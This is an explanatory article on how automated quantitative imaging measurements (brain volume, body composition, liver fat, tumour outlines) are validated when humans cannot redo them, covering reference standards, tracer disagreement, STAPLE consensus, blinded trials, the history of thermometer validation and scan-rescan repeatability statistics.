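# Validating AI measurements that humans cannot reproduce: the case of quantitative imaging

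## What the software measures and why a person cannot check it

Quantitative imaging means taking measurements from medical scans, such as the volume of a brain, the density of a vertebra or the amount of calcium in an artery. For most scans, a radiologist instead looks at the images and describes in words what they show, such as a fracture or a bleed. Software can now extract dozens or hundreds of measurements from the same images within minutes, and researchers and doctors use them to follow diseases, compare drugs and estimate risks. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (2026) counted 1,357 AI-enabled devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The main function of 78 of them is measurement, quantification or modelling.

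For many of these numbers, it is impractical or impossible to have a person repeat the measurement, which would be the obvious way to check it. The evidence has to come instead from repeated scans of the same person, scans of objects of known size, and records of what later happened to patients.

### From scan to number

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer calculates how strongly each small block of tissue, or voxel, weakens the beam. The result is a three-dimensional grid with one number per voxel, measured in Hounsfield units (HU). On this scale, water is 0, air is about −1,000, fat is about −100, and dense bone is many hundreds. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also produces a grid, but it uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to record the signal from hydrogen atoms, mostly in water and fat. The brightness of an ordinary MRI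 scan has no fixed unit, so the same tissue can look brighter on one scanner than on another.

To measure an organ such as the liver or the brain, a program first labels the voxels that belong to it. This step is called segmentation, and the program is now usually a neural network trained on scans with the organs already marked. The organ's volume is the number of marked voxels times the volume of one voxel, and its density is the mean or median of their HU values. Brune, Høgestøl and colleagues (2020), in *LesionQuant for Assessment of MRI in Multiple Sclerosis*, used MRI voxels of 1.3 by 1.3 by 1.2 millimetres, or about two cubic millimetres each. A brain of 1,300 millilitres fills about 640,000 voxels of that size. Most of the difficulty in segmentation is at the edge, where one voxel may contain half brain and half fluid.

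In automated volumetry, software measures the volume of the brain or other organs. Brune and colleagues ran a commercial program, LesionQuant, on two MRI scans from each of 56 people with multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The scans were taken about four and a half years apart, and each report took around ten minutes. The brain had shrunk in 51 of the patients, on average by 20.5 millilitres, or 1.59%.

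Opportunistic screening takes health measurements from a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason. *Methodology for a fully automated pipeline of AI-based body composition tools* (Garrett, Pickhardt and Summers, 2025) describes a set of programs for this, the OSCAR toolkit. It processes an abdominal CT scan in about 150 seconds and returns muscle and fat areas in square centimetres, the density of several vertebrae in HU, the volumes of four organs and a calcium score for the aorta, the body's main artery. To calculate the calcium score, the toolkit multiplies the area of calcified plaque in each slice by a factor from 1 to 4 that depends on the brightest voxel, then adds up the results. A slice with 20 square millimetres of plaque contributes 60 to the score if its brightest voxel is 399 HU and 80 if it is 400 HU.

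Radiomics differs most from the ordinary reading of scans. It uses formulas to compute large numbers of features from a region of a scan, usually a tumour; *The Challenges of Diagnostic Imaging in the Era of Big Data* (2019) mentions up to hundreds from a single image. Some features describe shape or overall brightness, while others describe texture, which is how the brightness of voxels relates to that of their neighbours. A typical output would be an entropy of, say, 4.6, where a higher value means a more irregular mix of bright and dark.

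### Why a person cannot redo the measurement

People can produce some of these numbers, but only slowly. A trained person takes at least 45 minutes to trace a single hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, according to *A Semi-Automated Pipeline for the Segmentation of Rhesus Macaque Hippocampus* (2014). That is around two hours per brain, after months of training. *Beyond BMI* (2025) reports that a technician takes 15 to 20 minutes to outline the tissues in one abdominal CT slice, while software takes about 350 milliseconds per scan. Garrett and colleagues cite a review of 11,699 CT examinations. Outlining one slice from each by hand would take about 3,000 to 3,900 hours, roughly two years of full-time work, and would not provide any organ volumes.

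People can still check these measurements, but only in part. Garrett and colleagues want their values to approximate what a trained observer with enough time and suitable tools could obtain, so a person can trace a sample of scans and compare the results. The toolkit also produces images with the segmentation laid over the scan, which a doctor can inspect in seconds. However, checking a sample is a poor way to find rare faults. At least one tool failed in 268 of the 11,699 examinations, or 2.3%, most often by marking too much fat around the organs and too little under the skin. Someone who inspected 100 of those scans at random would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no failure. Automatic limits help catch the worst errors, but the limits are wide. The toolkit accepts any liver volume from 100 to 5,000 millilitres, so it would accept one that the software had overestimated by 20%.

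A visual check also covers only what a person can see. *Opportunistic computed tomography assessment of bone, muscle, and adipose tissue* (Liu and Ge, 2026) describes a study by Westerhoff and colleagues that measured vertebral density in 538,946 CT examinations. In a sample, the software's placement of the measuring region agreed with the visual check in more than 99% of cases. The study also found that the scanner model and X-ray tube voltage substantially shifted the density values, which a person could not detect by checking where the region was placed.

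A person cannot check a measurement of yearly brain shrinkage because the change is too small. Sastre-Garriga, Pareto and colleagues (2020), in *MAGNIMS consensus recommendations on the use of brain and spinal cord atrophy*, give a normal yearly loss of 0.05% of brain volume at ages 20 to 30 and 0.3% at ages 60 to 70. They report 0.4% a year as a proposed cut-off for disease in MS. For a brain of 1,300 millilitres, 0.4% is about five millilitres, or a teaspoon. Spread evenly over the folded surface of the brain, very roughly 2,000 square centimetres, that loss would be a layer about 0.026 millimetres thick, a fiftieth of the width of one of Brune and colleagues' voxels. For a person in their sixties, normal yearly loss and the cut-off differ by a little over one millilitre.

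Software can estimate such a change because it pools a very large number of edge voxels, so chance errors mostly cancel. Errors that shift the edge in the same direction everywhere remain in the result. If the contrast between brain and fluid differed slightly between scans and moved the whole edge inwards by a fiftieth of a voxel, the result would look like a year of disease, and nobody comparing the two outlines on a screen would notice.

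The LesionQuant study shows how little a human reader can settle about small changes in brain volume. The neuroradiologist, a specialist in brain scans, saw increased shrinkage in about a dozen of the 56 patients, while the software measured some loss in 51. The software also ranks each brain against those of healthy people of the same age and sex. That rank fell by more than ten percentile points in ten patients. The neuroradiologist had seen increased shrinkage in six of them, and in about six others whose rank had not fallen that far. Brune and colleagues treated the neuroradiologist's reading as the gold standard, which is reasonable for large changes but cannot show who was right about small ones. Reading shrinkage by eye is also imprecise. In *Radiological Reporting of Brain Atrophy in MRI* (2025), radiologists' written reports agreed only modestly with structured visual scales (kappa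 of 0.21 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

In the remaining five patients the software measured growth, by 6.8 millilitres on average. Adult brains do not regrow that much tissue. Swelling or a change in body fluids may explain some of the increase, and measurement error probably explains some too. Whatever the cause, a single person's result can be off by more than the shrinkage the disease causes in a year. A human reader can still reject a blurred scan or an outline that cuts off part of the brain. The other available checks are to scan the same person again before anything can have changed, or to run the software on artificial scans with a known amount of shrinkage.

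Texture values present a different problem, because no human judgement corresponds to them. A radiologist cannot look at a tumour and judge whether its entropy should be 4.6 or 4.9. *Radiomics and artificial intelligence in prostate cancer* (2022) recommends radiomic features partly because they may capture traits of disease that the naked eye misses, but a radiologist could not confirm such traits by eye. If a second program calculates the same value, that is good evidence that both programs apply the formula correctly to that image. Researchers can still test whether the value stays stable when the same tumour is scanned again, and whether it is related to the tumour's biology.

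A person cannot check a risk score against the scan either, but here the reason is that the score predicts future events. *A Review of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Abdominal Imaging* (2023) describes work by Pickhardt and colleagues on 9,223 adults without symptoms who had CT scans to screen for bowel cancer. Software measured calcium in the aorta, muscle density, the ratio of deep to surface fat, liver density and vertebral density, and these measures predicted heart attacks and similar events better than body-mass index did. A person with enough patience could check each of the five inputs, but not the risk itself. The only way to check the risk is to wait and see what happens, and this works only for groups. Of ten people with a true risk of 10%, nine on average will stay well, and their good health does not show that the score was wrong.

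### Bias, precision and the missing true value

In metrology, the science of measurement, the measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to capture. It needs careful definition because two programs that define it differently can give different results with neither in error. For example, LesionQuant includes the brain stem in brain volume, while FreeSurfer, the research program that Brune and colleagues compared it with, leaves it out. Body-composition programs likewise differ in whether they count fat inside a muscle as muscle.

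Bias is the average difference between the measured and the true value. Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Suppose a hippocampus has a true volume of 3.50 millilitres. A program that returns 3.29, 3.30 and 3.31 is precise but has a bias of −0.20 millilitres. One that returns 3.20, 3.50 and 3.80 has no bias in these three tries but is imprecise. Which fault matters more depends on how the measurement is used. If the first program's bias is constant, it will still measure a loss of 0.10 millilitres correctly, because subtracting one value from the other cancels the bias. But the bias will mislead a doctor who compares a single value with a healthy range from a different program.

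Testing precision only requires repeating the measurement. But according to FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), bias cannot be evaluated if the true value is unknown. The measurement can instead be compared with a reference standard, an accepted method with errors of its own, such as an expert's tracing or a tissue sample. It can also be tested on a phantom, an object or computer model with known properties. The European Society of Radiology's *ESR Statement on the Validation of Imaging Biomarkers* (Alberich-Bayarri, Sourbron and colleagues, 2020) likewise states that every imaging biomarker can have its precision tested, while accuracy requires a ground truth. Its example of a poor reference is the grading of liver fat by pathologists. MRI gives a continuous percentage, whereas a pathologist sorts tissue samples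 into a few broad grades, so the reference is coarser than the measurement being tested.

How much error is tolerable also depends on what the measurement is used for. Alberich-Bayarri and colleagues propose a general limit of 15% for both variation between repeated measurements and relative error. A brain-volume program could meet both limits and still be useless for detecting a loss of 0.4% a year.

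The FDA links the amount of testing to how well a user can catch errors. An expert who inspects the result of a semi-automated tool will usually spot gross errors but may miss modest errors and small biases. With a fully automated tool, no expert inspects the result, so the FDA asks manufacturers for stronger evidence, fuller information about uncertainty, and help in recognising when the output is wrong and the error is hard to see.

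### Three questions about any imaging biomarker

A quantitative imaging biomarker is a number from a medical image that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. Moskowitz (2022), in *Assessing New Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers*, sets three requirements for a useful one. It must measure what it is supposed to measure (technical performance, which Moskowitz calls analytic validity). It must be related to patient outcomes (clinical validity). Using it must also benefit patients or public health (clinical usefulness).

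The FDA illustrates the first boundary with a narrowed blood vessel. Software that calculates the percentage of narrowing from the ratio of two vessel diameters makes a measurement, which the agency's guidance on technical performance covers. The guidance does not cover using that percentage to estimate the probability of a heart attack, which requires clinical evidence.

Whether a program measures something accurately is a separate question from whether the measurement predicts health. A program could measure the volume of the spleen almost perfectly in people for whom that volume has no bearing on health. The opposite case is more likely to mislead. A badly measured "muscle" value that partly reflects age would predict death quite well, because age does, so the prediction would be little evidence that the program had found the muscle. Alberich-Bayarri and colleagues allow researchers who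 have no reference value to use a biomarker's relation to disease instead, but they add that this supports its clinical usability and leaves its accuracy unknown.

The evidence gets weaker from the first question to the third. Liu and Ge judge that measuring muscle area on CT is technically well validated, but that its links to outcomes, and the thresholds doctors might use, vary with the disease and the method. They found only limited evidence that patients do better when automated reporting of bone, muscle and fat is a routine service.

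## Comparing the software with human readers and tissue samples

Developers usually begin testing a measurement program by comparing its results with a reference standard, such as an expert's outline of an organ or, for liver fat, a tissue sample. For some measurements, the reference now has larger errors than the software. When the two results differ, developers cannot tell from the comparison alone which is wrong.

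### How far expert tracers differ

To measure a hippocampus by hand, a person marks its edge on the scan slice by slice, following written anatomical guidelines. In *Bigger is better!*, a study of hippocampal volume and memory in healthy young men, the tracer first rotated each brain to line up with the long axis of the hippocampus. The tracer then outlined the hippocampus from the side, used that outline to guide tracing on the slices that run from back to front, and inspected the finished shape in three dimensions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.98 for repeated tracings of ten brains by the same person and 0.92 for tracings by two people. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between brains, so 1 means the tracings agree perfectly.

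Two tracers can agree on a volume and still mark different tissue. *A Novel Approach for Manual Segmentation of the Amygdala and Hippocampus* reports tracings of newborns' brains. For the amygdala, a small structure next to the hippocampus, the ICC for volume was at least 0.92, but the Dice score was only 0.52 to 0.55. A Dice score is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. If two outlines have the same volume and a Dice score of 0.55, 45% of each lies outside the other. The tracers had placed the amygdala in systematically different positions. Dice scores for the hippocampus were higher, at 0.75 to 0.78.

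Some disagreement arises because the structure is defined in different ways. *Qualitative and Quantitative Comparison of Hippocampal Volumetric Software Applications* (Mangesius, Haider and colleagues, 2022) compared programs that follow different protocols. One protocol includes the alveus, a thin layer of nerve fibres on the surface of the hippocampus, while another cuts off the tail where it turns upwards. The field has no generally accepted gold standard, so the researchers compared each program with the average of all of them. They acknowledge that adding another program could change that average.

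Experts may also disagree about whether a tumour is there. In *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two physicians outlined brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere, in scans of 105 patients. Of the tumours that at least one of them marked, one physician marked 88.5% and the other 79.8%. Their outlines had an average Dice score of 0.80. Small differences in outline can produce a score like this. If one person draws a round tumour as 10 millimetres wide and another draws it as 11, their edges are half a millimetre apart, but the second volume is 33% larger and the Dice score is 0.86.

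### Merging several tracings into one reference

Because single tracings vary so much, *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation* (2022), a recommendation from two European radiology and cancer-research organisations, advises researchers to collect as many as possible and combine them. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which a voxel belongs to the organ if more than half of the tracers marked it. This vote gives careless tracers the same weight as careful ones. *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) introduced a method that estimates the true outline and each tracer's reliability together.

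STAPLE describes each tracer with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of the organ's voxels that the tracer marks. Specificity is the share of voxels outside the organ that the tracer leaves unmarked. Nobody knows these numbers at the start, because nobody knows the true outline, so the algorithm works in rounds:

1. Choose starting values for every tracer's sensitivity and specificity. Also choose a prior, *w*, which is the probability that a voxel belongs to the organ before anyone looks at the tracings.
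2. For each voxel, calculate the probability *u* that it belongs to the organ: *u* = *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*). Here *a* is the probability of this pattern of marks if the voxel is inside the organ. To get it, multiply together the sensitivity of each tracer who marked the voxel and one minus the sensitivity of each tracer who did not. The probability of the same pattern if the voxel is outside is *b*. To get that, multiply one minus the specificity of each tracer who marked it and the specificity of each tracer who did not.
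3. Update each tracer's sensitivity: add up *u* over the voxels that the tracer marked and divide by the sum of *u* over all voxels. Update specificity in the same way, using 1 − *u* and the voxels that the tracer left unmarked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then keep every voxel whose *u* exceeds a cut-off.

Suppose three tracers each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, and *w* is 0.5. If two of them mark a voxel, *a* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and *b* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099, so *u* is 0.999. If only one marks it, *a* is 0.009 and *b* is 0.0098, so *u* is 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, STAPLE keeps the voxel in the first case and drops it in the second, as a majority vote would.

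STAPLE's result can change even if the tracings do not. Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)*, showed that it depends on the prior and on how much empty background the image contains. Suppose the same three people trace the same organ in an image with ten times as much background and correctly leave all the extra area blank. Each tracer's specificity rises from 0.99 to 0.999, although nobody has traced more accurately. The voxel that only one person marked now has a *u* of 0.90, and STAPLE includes it even though the other two left it out. Researchers also choose different cut-offs. Han and colleagues used 0.5, *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used 0.95, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke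 patients* used 0.999.

STAPLE may not improve on simple voting. Van Leemput and Sabuncu, in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth*, showed that with many tracers, or when the image includes regions where everyone agrees, STAPLE amounts to keeping every voxel that a certain share of the tracers marked. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) reports that with five tracers, STAPLE missed the best solution in 55% of Van Leemput and Sabuncu's brain MRI tests. He's paper also compares the methods on simulated images with a known ellipse and five artificial tracers. When the ellipse filled 29% of the image, voting had a Dice score of 0.93 and STAPLE 0.91. When it filled 5%, voting scored 0.84 and STAPLE 0.28. The artificial tracers scattered false marks at random across the background, which people rarely do, so STAPLE's disadvantage is probably smaller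 with real tracings. A researcher who uses STAPLE for small tumours should still check its result against a vote.

No method of merging tracings can reveal an error that all the tracers share. STAPLE assumes that tracers make mistakes independently. If they all learned at the same hospital to leave out the tail of the hippocampus, the consensus will leave it out too, and STAPLE will rate them all as excellent. The stroke study apparently built its "virtual ground truth" from the outlines of the same six programs it was testing. Comparing the programs with such a reference can reveal one that differs from the others, but not an error that all six make in the same place. Statistical methods that rank programs without any reference also have to deal with shared errors.

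Han and colleagues found a related effect when they merged three physicians' outlines into a consensus. Two physicians drew in a similar way and had Dice scores of 0.95 and 0.97 against the consensus. The third scored 0.79, and the researchers' program scored 0.84. The researchers concluded that the scores mostly measured conformity with the prevailing style. The physicians also had an advantage over the program because the consensus included their own outlines but not the program's.

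### The ceiling on agreement

Errors in the reference limit how well even a perfect program can score. Suppose the true volumes of an organ vary between people with a variance of 1, and a human tracer adds random errors with a variance of 0.25. The tracer's volumes then have a variance of 1.25. A program that always returns the true volume will correlate with the tracer at only 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, while a program that reproduces all the tracer's errors will correlate at 1.

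| Program | Correlation with the tracer | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Copies half of each human error | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Copies every human error in full | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Makes its own errors, as large as the tracer's | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Choosing the program that agrees best with the tracer would mean rejecting the perfect one. The last two programs are equally accurate but score 1.00 and 0.80.

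Researchers can estimate this ceiling by having two people trace the same scans. Two tracers with independent errors of this size would correlate at 1/1.25, or 0.80, and the ceiling is the square root of that figure. *Bigger is better!* reports an agreement of 0.92 between tracers for the adult hippocampus, which gives a ceiling of about 0.96, although ten brains are too few for a precise estimate. A program that correlated at 0.99 with one of those tracers would probably have learned some of that person's errors. Averaging the measurements of several tracers raises the ceiling. With three tracers, the error variance in the earlier example falls to 0.083, and a perfect program would score 0.96. Averaging helps only to the extent that the tracers' errors are independent.

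The same distinction matters for programs that learn from human tracings. A neural network cannot learn to predict a slip of the hand, because nothing in the scan indicates when one will happen. Over many scans the slips largely cancel out, and the network can become more consistent than the people who traced them. But it can learn a habit, such as always drawing slightly outside the edge. If the same people then trace the test scans, their tracings will share this habit with the program's outlines, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

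Tracings from another hospital are a better test, although differences in protocol may look like mistakes. Han and colleagues trained their program on outlines from one hospital and tested it on scans that other physicians had outlined. The program's Dice score against the main physician was 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the second physician. The program may make fewer random errors than the second physician, or it may happen to share more of the main physician's habits.

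### How MRI overtook the liver biopsy

Doctors traditionally measured liver fat by biopsy, in which a needle removes a thin core of tissue and a pathologist estimates what share of the cells contain fat droplets. A core 20 millimetres long and 1.2 millimetres wide has a volume of about 0.023 millilitres, roughly one part in 65,000 of a 1,500-millilitre liver. Disease also affects some parts of the liver more than others. In 2005, Ratziu and colleagues took two samples from each of 51 people with fatty liver disease. The pairs agreed better on fat grade than on any other feature, but not perfectly. For scarring, they differed by at least one stage in 41% of patients.

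Reading the sample adds more error. Pathologists commonly use four grades for the share of cells that contain fat: under 5%, 5 to 33%, 34 to 66%, and more than 66%. If a patient's share falls from 60% to 40%, the grade stays the same. If two pathologists estimate 32% and 35% from the same slide, they give different grades.

MRI can measure fat across the whole liver. Hydrogen nuclei in fat and water give signals at slightly different frequencies, so the two signals move in and out of phase. The scanner records the combined signal at several moments, and software calculates how much came from fat and how much from water. The fat fraction is the fat signal divided by the total, so 15 units from fat and 85 from water give 15%. A pathologist instead measures the share of cells with visible fat droplets, so the two percentages need not match.

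In 2013, Noureddin and colleagues compared the methods in 50 patients at the start of a drug trial and again after 24 weeks. The MRI values agreed almost perfectly with magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which analyses the fat and water signals from a small region in more detail. Patients whose fat fraction rose or fell by at least one percentage point had matching changes in body weight and blood tests of liver damage. The biopsy grades were too coarse to show such small changes.

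The agreement between MRI and biopsy could not have shown that MRI was better, since errors in the biopsy would lower the score of even a perfect scan. The case for MRI depends instead on evidence from spectroscopy, body weight and blood tests. Spectroscopy relies on much of the same physics as MRI, so the two could share some errors. Body weight and blood tests are more independent, but they measure liver fat only indirectly. MRI has surpassed biopsy only for measuring fat, and doctors can still use a biopsy to look for inflammation and scarring, which the fat fraction does not measure.

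### Blinded trials of software against people

Another approach is to have experts correct a measurement without knowing who or what made it. He, Kwan and colleagues did this in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (2023) with EchoNet, a program that measures ejection fraction from ultrasound videos of the heart. Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. If the chamber holds 120 millilitres when full and 54 after it contracts, the ejection fraction is 55%. Doctors use it to decide, for example, whether to consider an implanted defibrillator, for which the threshold is 35%.

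The researchers randomly assigned 3,495 existing ultrasound studies to either the software or a sonographer, a specialist in taking and measuring such scans, for a first reading. A cardiologist then saw the full study with that reading's outline of the chamber and could adjust it. When asked who had made the first reading, the cardiologists guessed correctly for 32% of the studies, guessed wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. They changed 16.8% of the software's readings and 27.2% of the sonographers' by more than five percentage points. Their changes moved 1.3% of the software's readings and 3.1% of the sonographers' across the 35% threshold.

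A reading that needs less correction is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a heart has a true ejection fraction of 50%, but cardiologists tend to read such hearts as 46%. Software trained on similar readings also gives 46%, and the cardiologist leaves it unchanged. A sonographer's estimate of 52% is closer to the truth, but the cardiologist lowers it by six points.

The trial also found signs of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. The cardiologists' final readings differed from the first readings by an average of 2.8 points when the software had made the first reading and 3.8 when a sonographer had. They differed more, by 6.3 and 7.2 points, from the report a cardiologist had written on the same scan before the trial. The cardiologists evidently accepted many first readings that they would not have arrived at themselves.

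The comparison with the earlier reports is more informative, because the cardiologists who wrote them had not seen the trial's first readings. The final readings were about one point closer to those reports when the software had gone first, which suggests that the software reduced random variation. The comparison could not reveal a bias shared by the software and the cardiologists, which is possible because EchoNet also learned from people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Expanding Universe of Cardio-Oncology* describes a version trained on 10,030 annotated videos. Testing for a shared bias would require a separate measurement of the same hearts, such as MRI, which the trial did not include. The trial does show that, at one hospital, the software could take over the first reading without creating more corrections, and that it saved a median of about two minutes of a sonographer's time per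 study.

Han and colleagues have since used blinding to judge tumour outlines. They showed physicians two outlines of the same tumour and asked which was better, without saying whether a colleague or the program had drawn each one. No physician judged their own work. The physicians preferred the program's outline in 81 to 87% of its comparisons with a physician's. After the researchers adjusted for differences between judges and patients, the estimated preference was only 55 to 56%. The adjustment also included a penalty that pulls estimates towards 50%, so the real strength of the preference is uncertain.

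Recognising a good outline is easier than drawing one, so this method avoids some of the errors in hand tracing. However, it still measures what looks right to a physician. The comparisons covered only 20 patients and only tumours that the program and all the physicians had found. The physicians also caught a serious fault in the program, which had outlined only the bright rim of some tumours with a dark centre.

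### How scientists validated the first thermometers

Scientists faced the same problem when they had several kinds of thermometer and no reason to trust any one of them, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature*. Early thermometers contained different liquids. Makers could mark each one 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but their readings differed between those points. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one with alcohol reads 44 and one with water reads 26, according to NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, scientists would have needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted. They could not settle the question with theory either, because nobody can apply a theory of temperature to real objects before choosing a way to measure it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of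 Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains.

In 1772, the natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this by mixing hot and ice-cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. When the calculated value was 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7. But the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, and the chemist John Dalton argued that nobody had established this. De Luc's calculated temperatures could therefore have been wrong, just as a hand-drawn outline can be.

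In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tried the more modest test of checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. At around 350 degrees, mercury thermometers made with two kinds of glass differed by 6.5 degrees, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This was a good reason to stop using mercury as the standard at high temperatures, but it did not prove that air thermometers were right, as Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Two types of thermometer could each pass Regnault's test and still disagree with each other.

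Chang argues that scientists reach a reliable standard through successive correction, which he calls epistemic iteration. People began with their sense of hot and cold. They came to trust the thermoscope, which shows whether something is warmer or colder but gives no number, because it mostly agreed with that sense, and then they used it to correct the sense. In an example from NYU's notes, someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water. The water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, but a thermoscope shows that its temperature is the same throughout. Thermometers with numbers later improved on the thermoscope. Each new standard had to agree broadly with the old one but could correct it in particular cases.

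Liver fat measurement developed in a similar way. Researchers took MRI seriously partly because its values rose with the biopsy grade, and they now use it to detect changes that the biopsy misses. Successive correction works best when the methods have different weaknesses. Granados Mateo describes how an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers all put the freezing point of mercury at around −40 °C. Because these thermometers work on different principles, they were unlikely to share an error. Agreement between programs trained on the same hospital's tracings would be much weaker evidence.

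The hippocampus is also hard to measure because its boundary is partly a matter of convention. Even with better scanners and software, researchers would still have to choose whether to include the alveus. Regnault's kind of test is still possible, since it needs neither a true value nor an agreed boundary. Its simplest form in imaging is to scan the same person twice.

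## Scanning the same person twice

A brain does not change noticeably in volume in five minutes, so if someone has an MRI scan, gets off the table, and lies down again for a second scan, almost all of the difference between the two measured volumes is error. This holds even if nobody knows the true volume. Studies that scan people twice in this way measure repeatability, which is how closely measurements of an unchanged person agree when the scanner, program and settings stay the same.

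Scanning the same person twice cannot reveal a constant bias, because the bias is the same in both scans and cancels out when one measurement is subtracted from the other (Ye, Lim and Huang, 2022, *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*).

### How researchers express repeatability

Suppose a program measures the hippocampus of three people, each scanned twice on the same day:

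| Person | First scan (ml) | Second scan (ml) | Difference (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.50 | 3.56 | +0.06 |
| B | 3.10 | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| C | 2.90 | 2.94 | +0.04 |

The **within-subject standard deviation** is the typical size of the random error in one measurement. For each person's pair of scans, the squared difference is halved because it contains the errors of two scans. The within-subject standard deviation is the square root of the average of these halved values over all the people. Here the three values are 0.0018, 0.0002 and 0.0008, their average is 0.00093, and the within-subject standard deviation is 0.031 millilitres.

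The **coefficient of variation** is that figure divided by the average measurement. The six volumes average 3.18 millilitres, so it is about 1%. A percentage is more useful when larger measurements have larger errors. *Multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging for radiotherapy response evaluation* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people with soft-tissue tumours had two scans before treatment. The error in measuring how freely water moves through the tumour did not depend on the size of the value, so the researchers used an absolute limit. The error in measuring the rate at which a contrast dye leaks into the tumour was larger for larger values, so they used a percentage and counted a change as real only if it was at least 65%.

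Two measurements of an unchanged person will differ by no more than the **repeatability coefficient** 95% of the time. It equals 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, times the within-subject standard deviation. The √2 allows for the errors in both scans, and the 1.96 is used because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. In the example, the coefficient is 0.085 millilitres. If person A's hippocampus measures 0.05 millilitres smaller next year, the difference could easily be measurement error.

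**Bland–Altman limits** are the average difference between the first and second scans, plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences. In the example they run from −0.05 to +0.11 millilitres. Their centre is above zero because the second scan gave a value 0.027 millilitres higher on average. Three people are too few to tell whether that was chance. In a larger study, the same difference could mean that something changes between scans, such as how still people lie.

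The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Researchers also use it to compare human tracers. If true hippocampal volumes have a standard deviation of 0.30 millilitres, the ICC is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.00093), or 0.99. If the same program measures a group whose true volumes have a standard deviation of only 0.05 millilitres, the ICC falls to 0.73, although the program is just as precise.

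A high ICC can therefore hide an error that matters for following one patient. Suppose brain volumes vary between people with a standard deviation of 8%, and a program has a within-subject standard deviation of 0.92%. The ICC for volume is 0.99. But if people's true yearly losses of brain volume have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the ICC for change over one year is only 0.05, because nearly all the variation in measured change is error. After four years of steady loss, it would be 0.46. *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples* (2025) treated the reliability of change as a separate question for this reason, and found that it depended on the length of follow-up and the number of scans.

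All these figures are estimates, and small studies give rough ones. Ye and colleagues set out a standard formula under which scanning 12 people twice gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.65 times the estimated within-subject standard deviation. With 110 people, the interval is 0.88 to 1.15 times the estimate.

### Seven programs for measuring the brain

*Scan-rescan reliability assessment of brain volumetric analysis across scanners and software solutions* (Bürkle, Nazzal and colleagues, 2025) compared seven programs on scans of twelve healthy adults (average age 35). Each person had two scans on each of six Siemens scanners on one day, getting out and lying down again between the two. On two of the scanners, most people had another pair of scans with a different head coil, the part that receives the signal.

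The researchers calculated the coefficient of variation of total brain volume for each pair of scans and reported the median for each program. The last two columns below convert the medians into the smallest change in one person that would be distinguishable from measurement error.

| Program | Median variation | Middle half of scan pairs | Median × 2.77 | Corrected for using a median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
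| AssemblyNet | 0.09% | 0.04–0.19% | 0.25% | 0.37% |
| AIRAscore | 0.09% | 0.05–0.18% | 0.25% | 0.37% |
| FastSurfer | 0.14% | 0.07–0.26% | 0.39% | 0.58% |
| FreeSurfer | 0.14% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.39% | 0.58% |
| SPM12 | 0.16% | 0.09–0.25% | 0.44% | 0.66% |
| syngo.via | 0.20% | 0.09–0.42% | 0.55% | 0.82% |
| Vol2Brain | 0.62% | 0.31–1.04% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The simple conversion gives a detectable change of about 0.25% for the best two programs and 1.7% for the worst, Vol2Brain. Bürkle and colleagues put yearly brain volume loss in multiple sclerosis (MS) at 0.5 to 1%. On these figures, the best programs could detect a year's loss in one patient, while Vol2Brain would need roughly two to three years.

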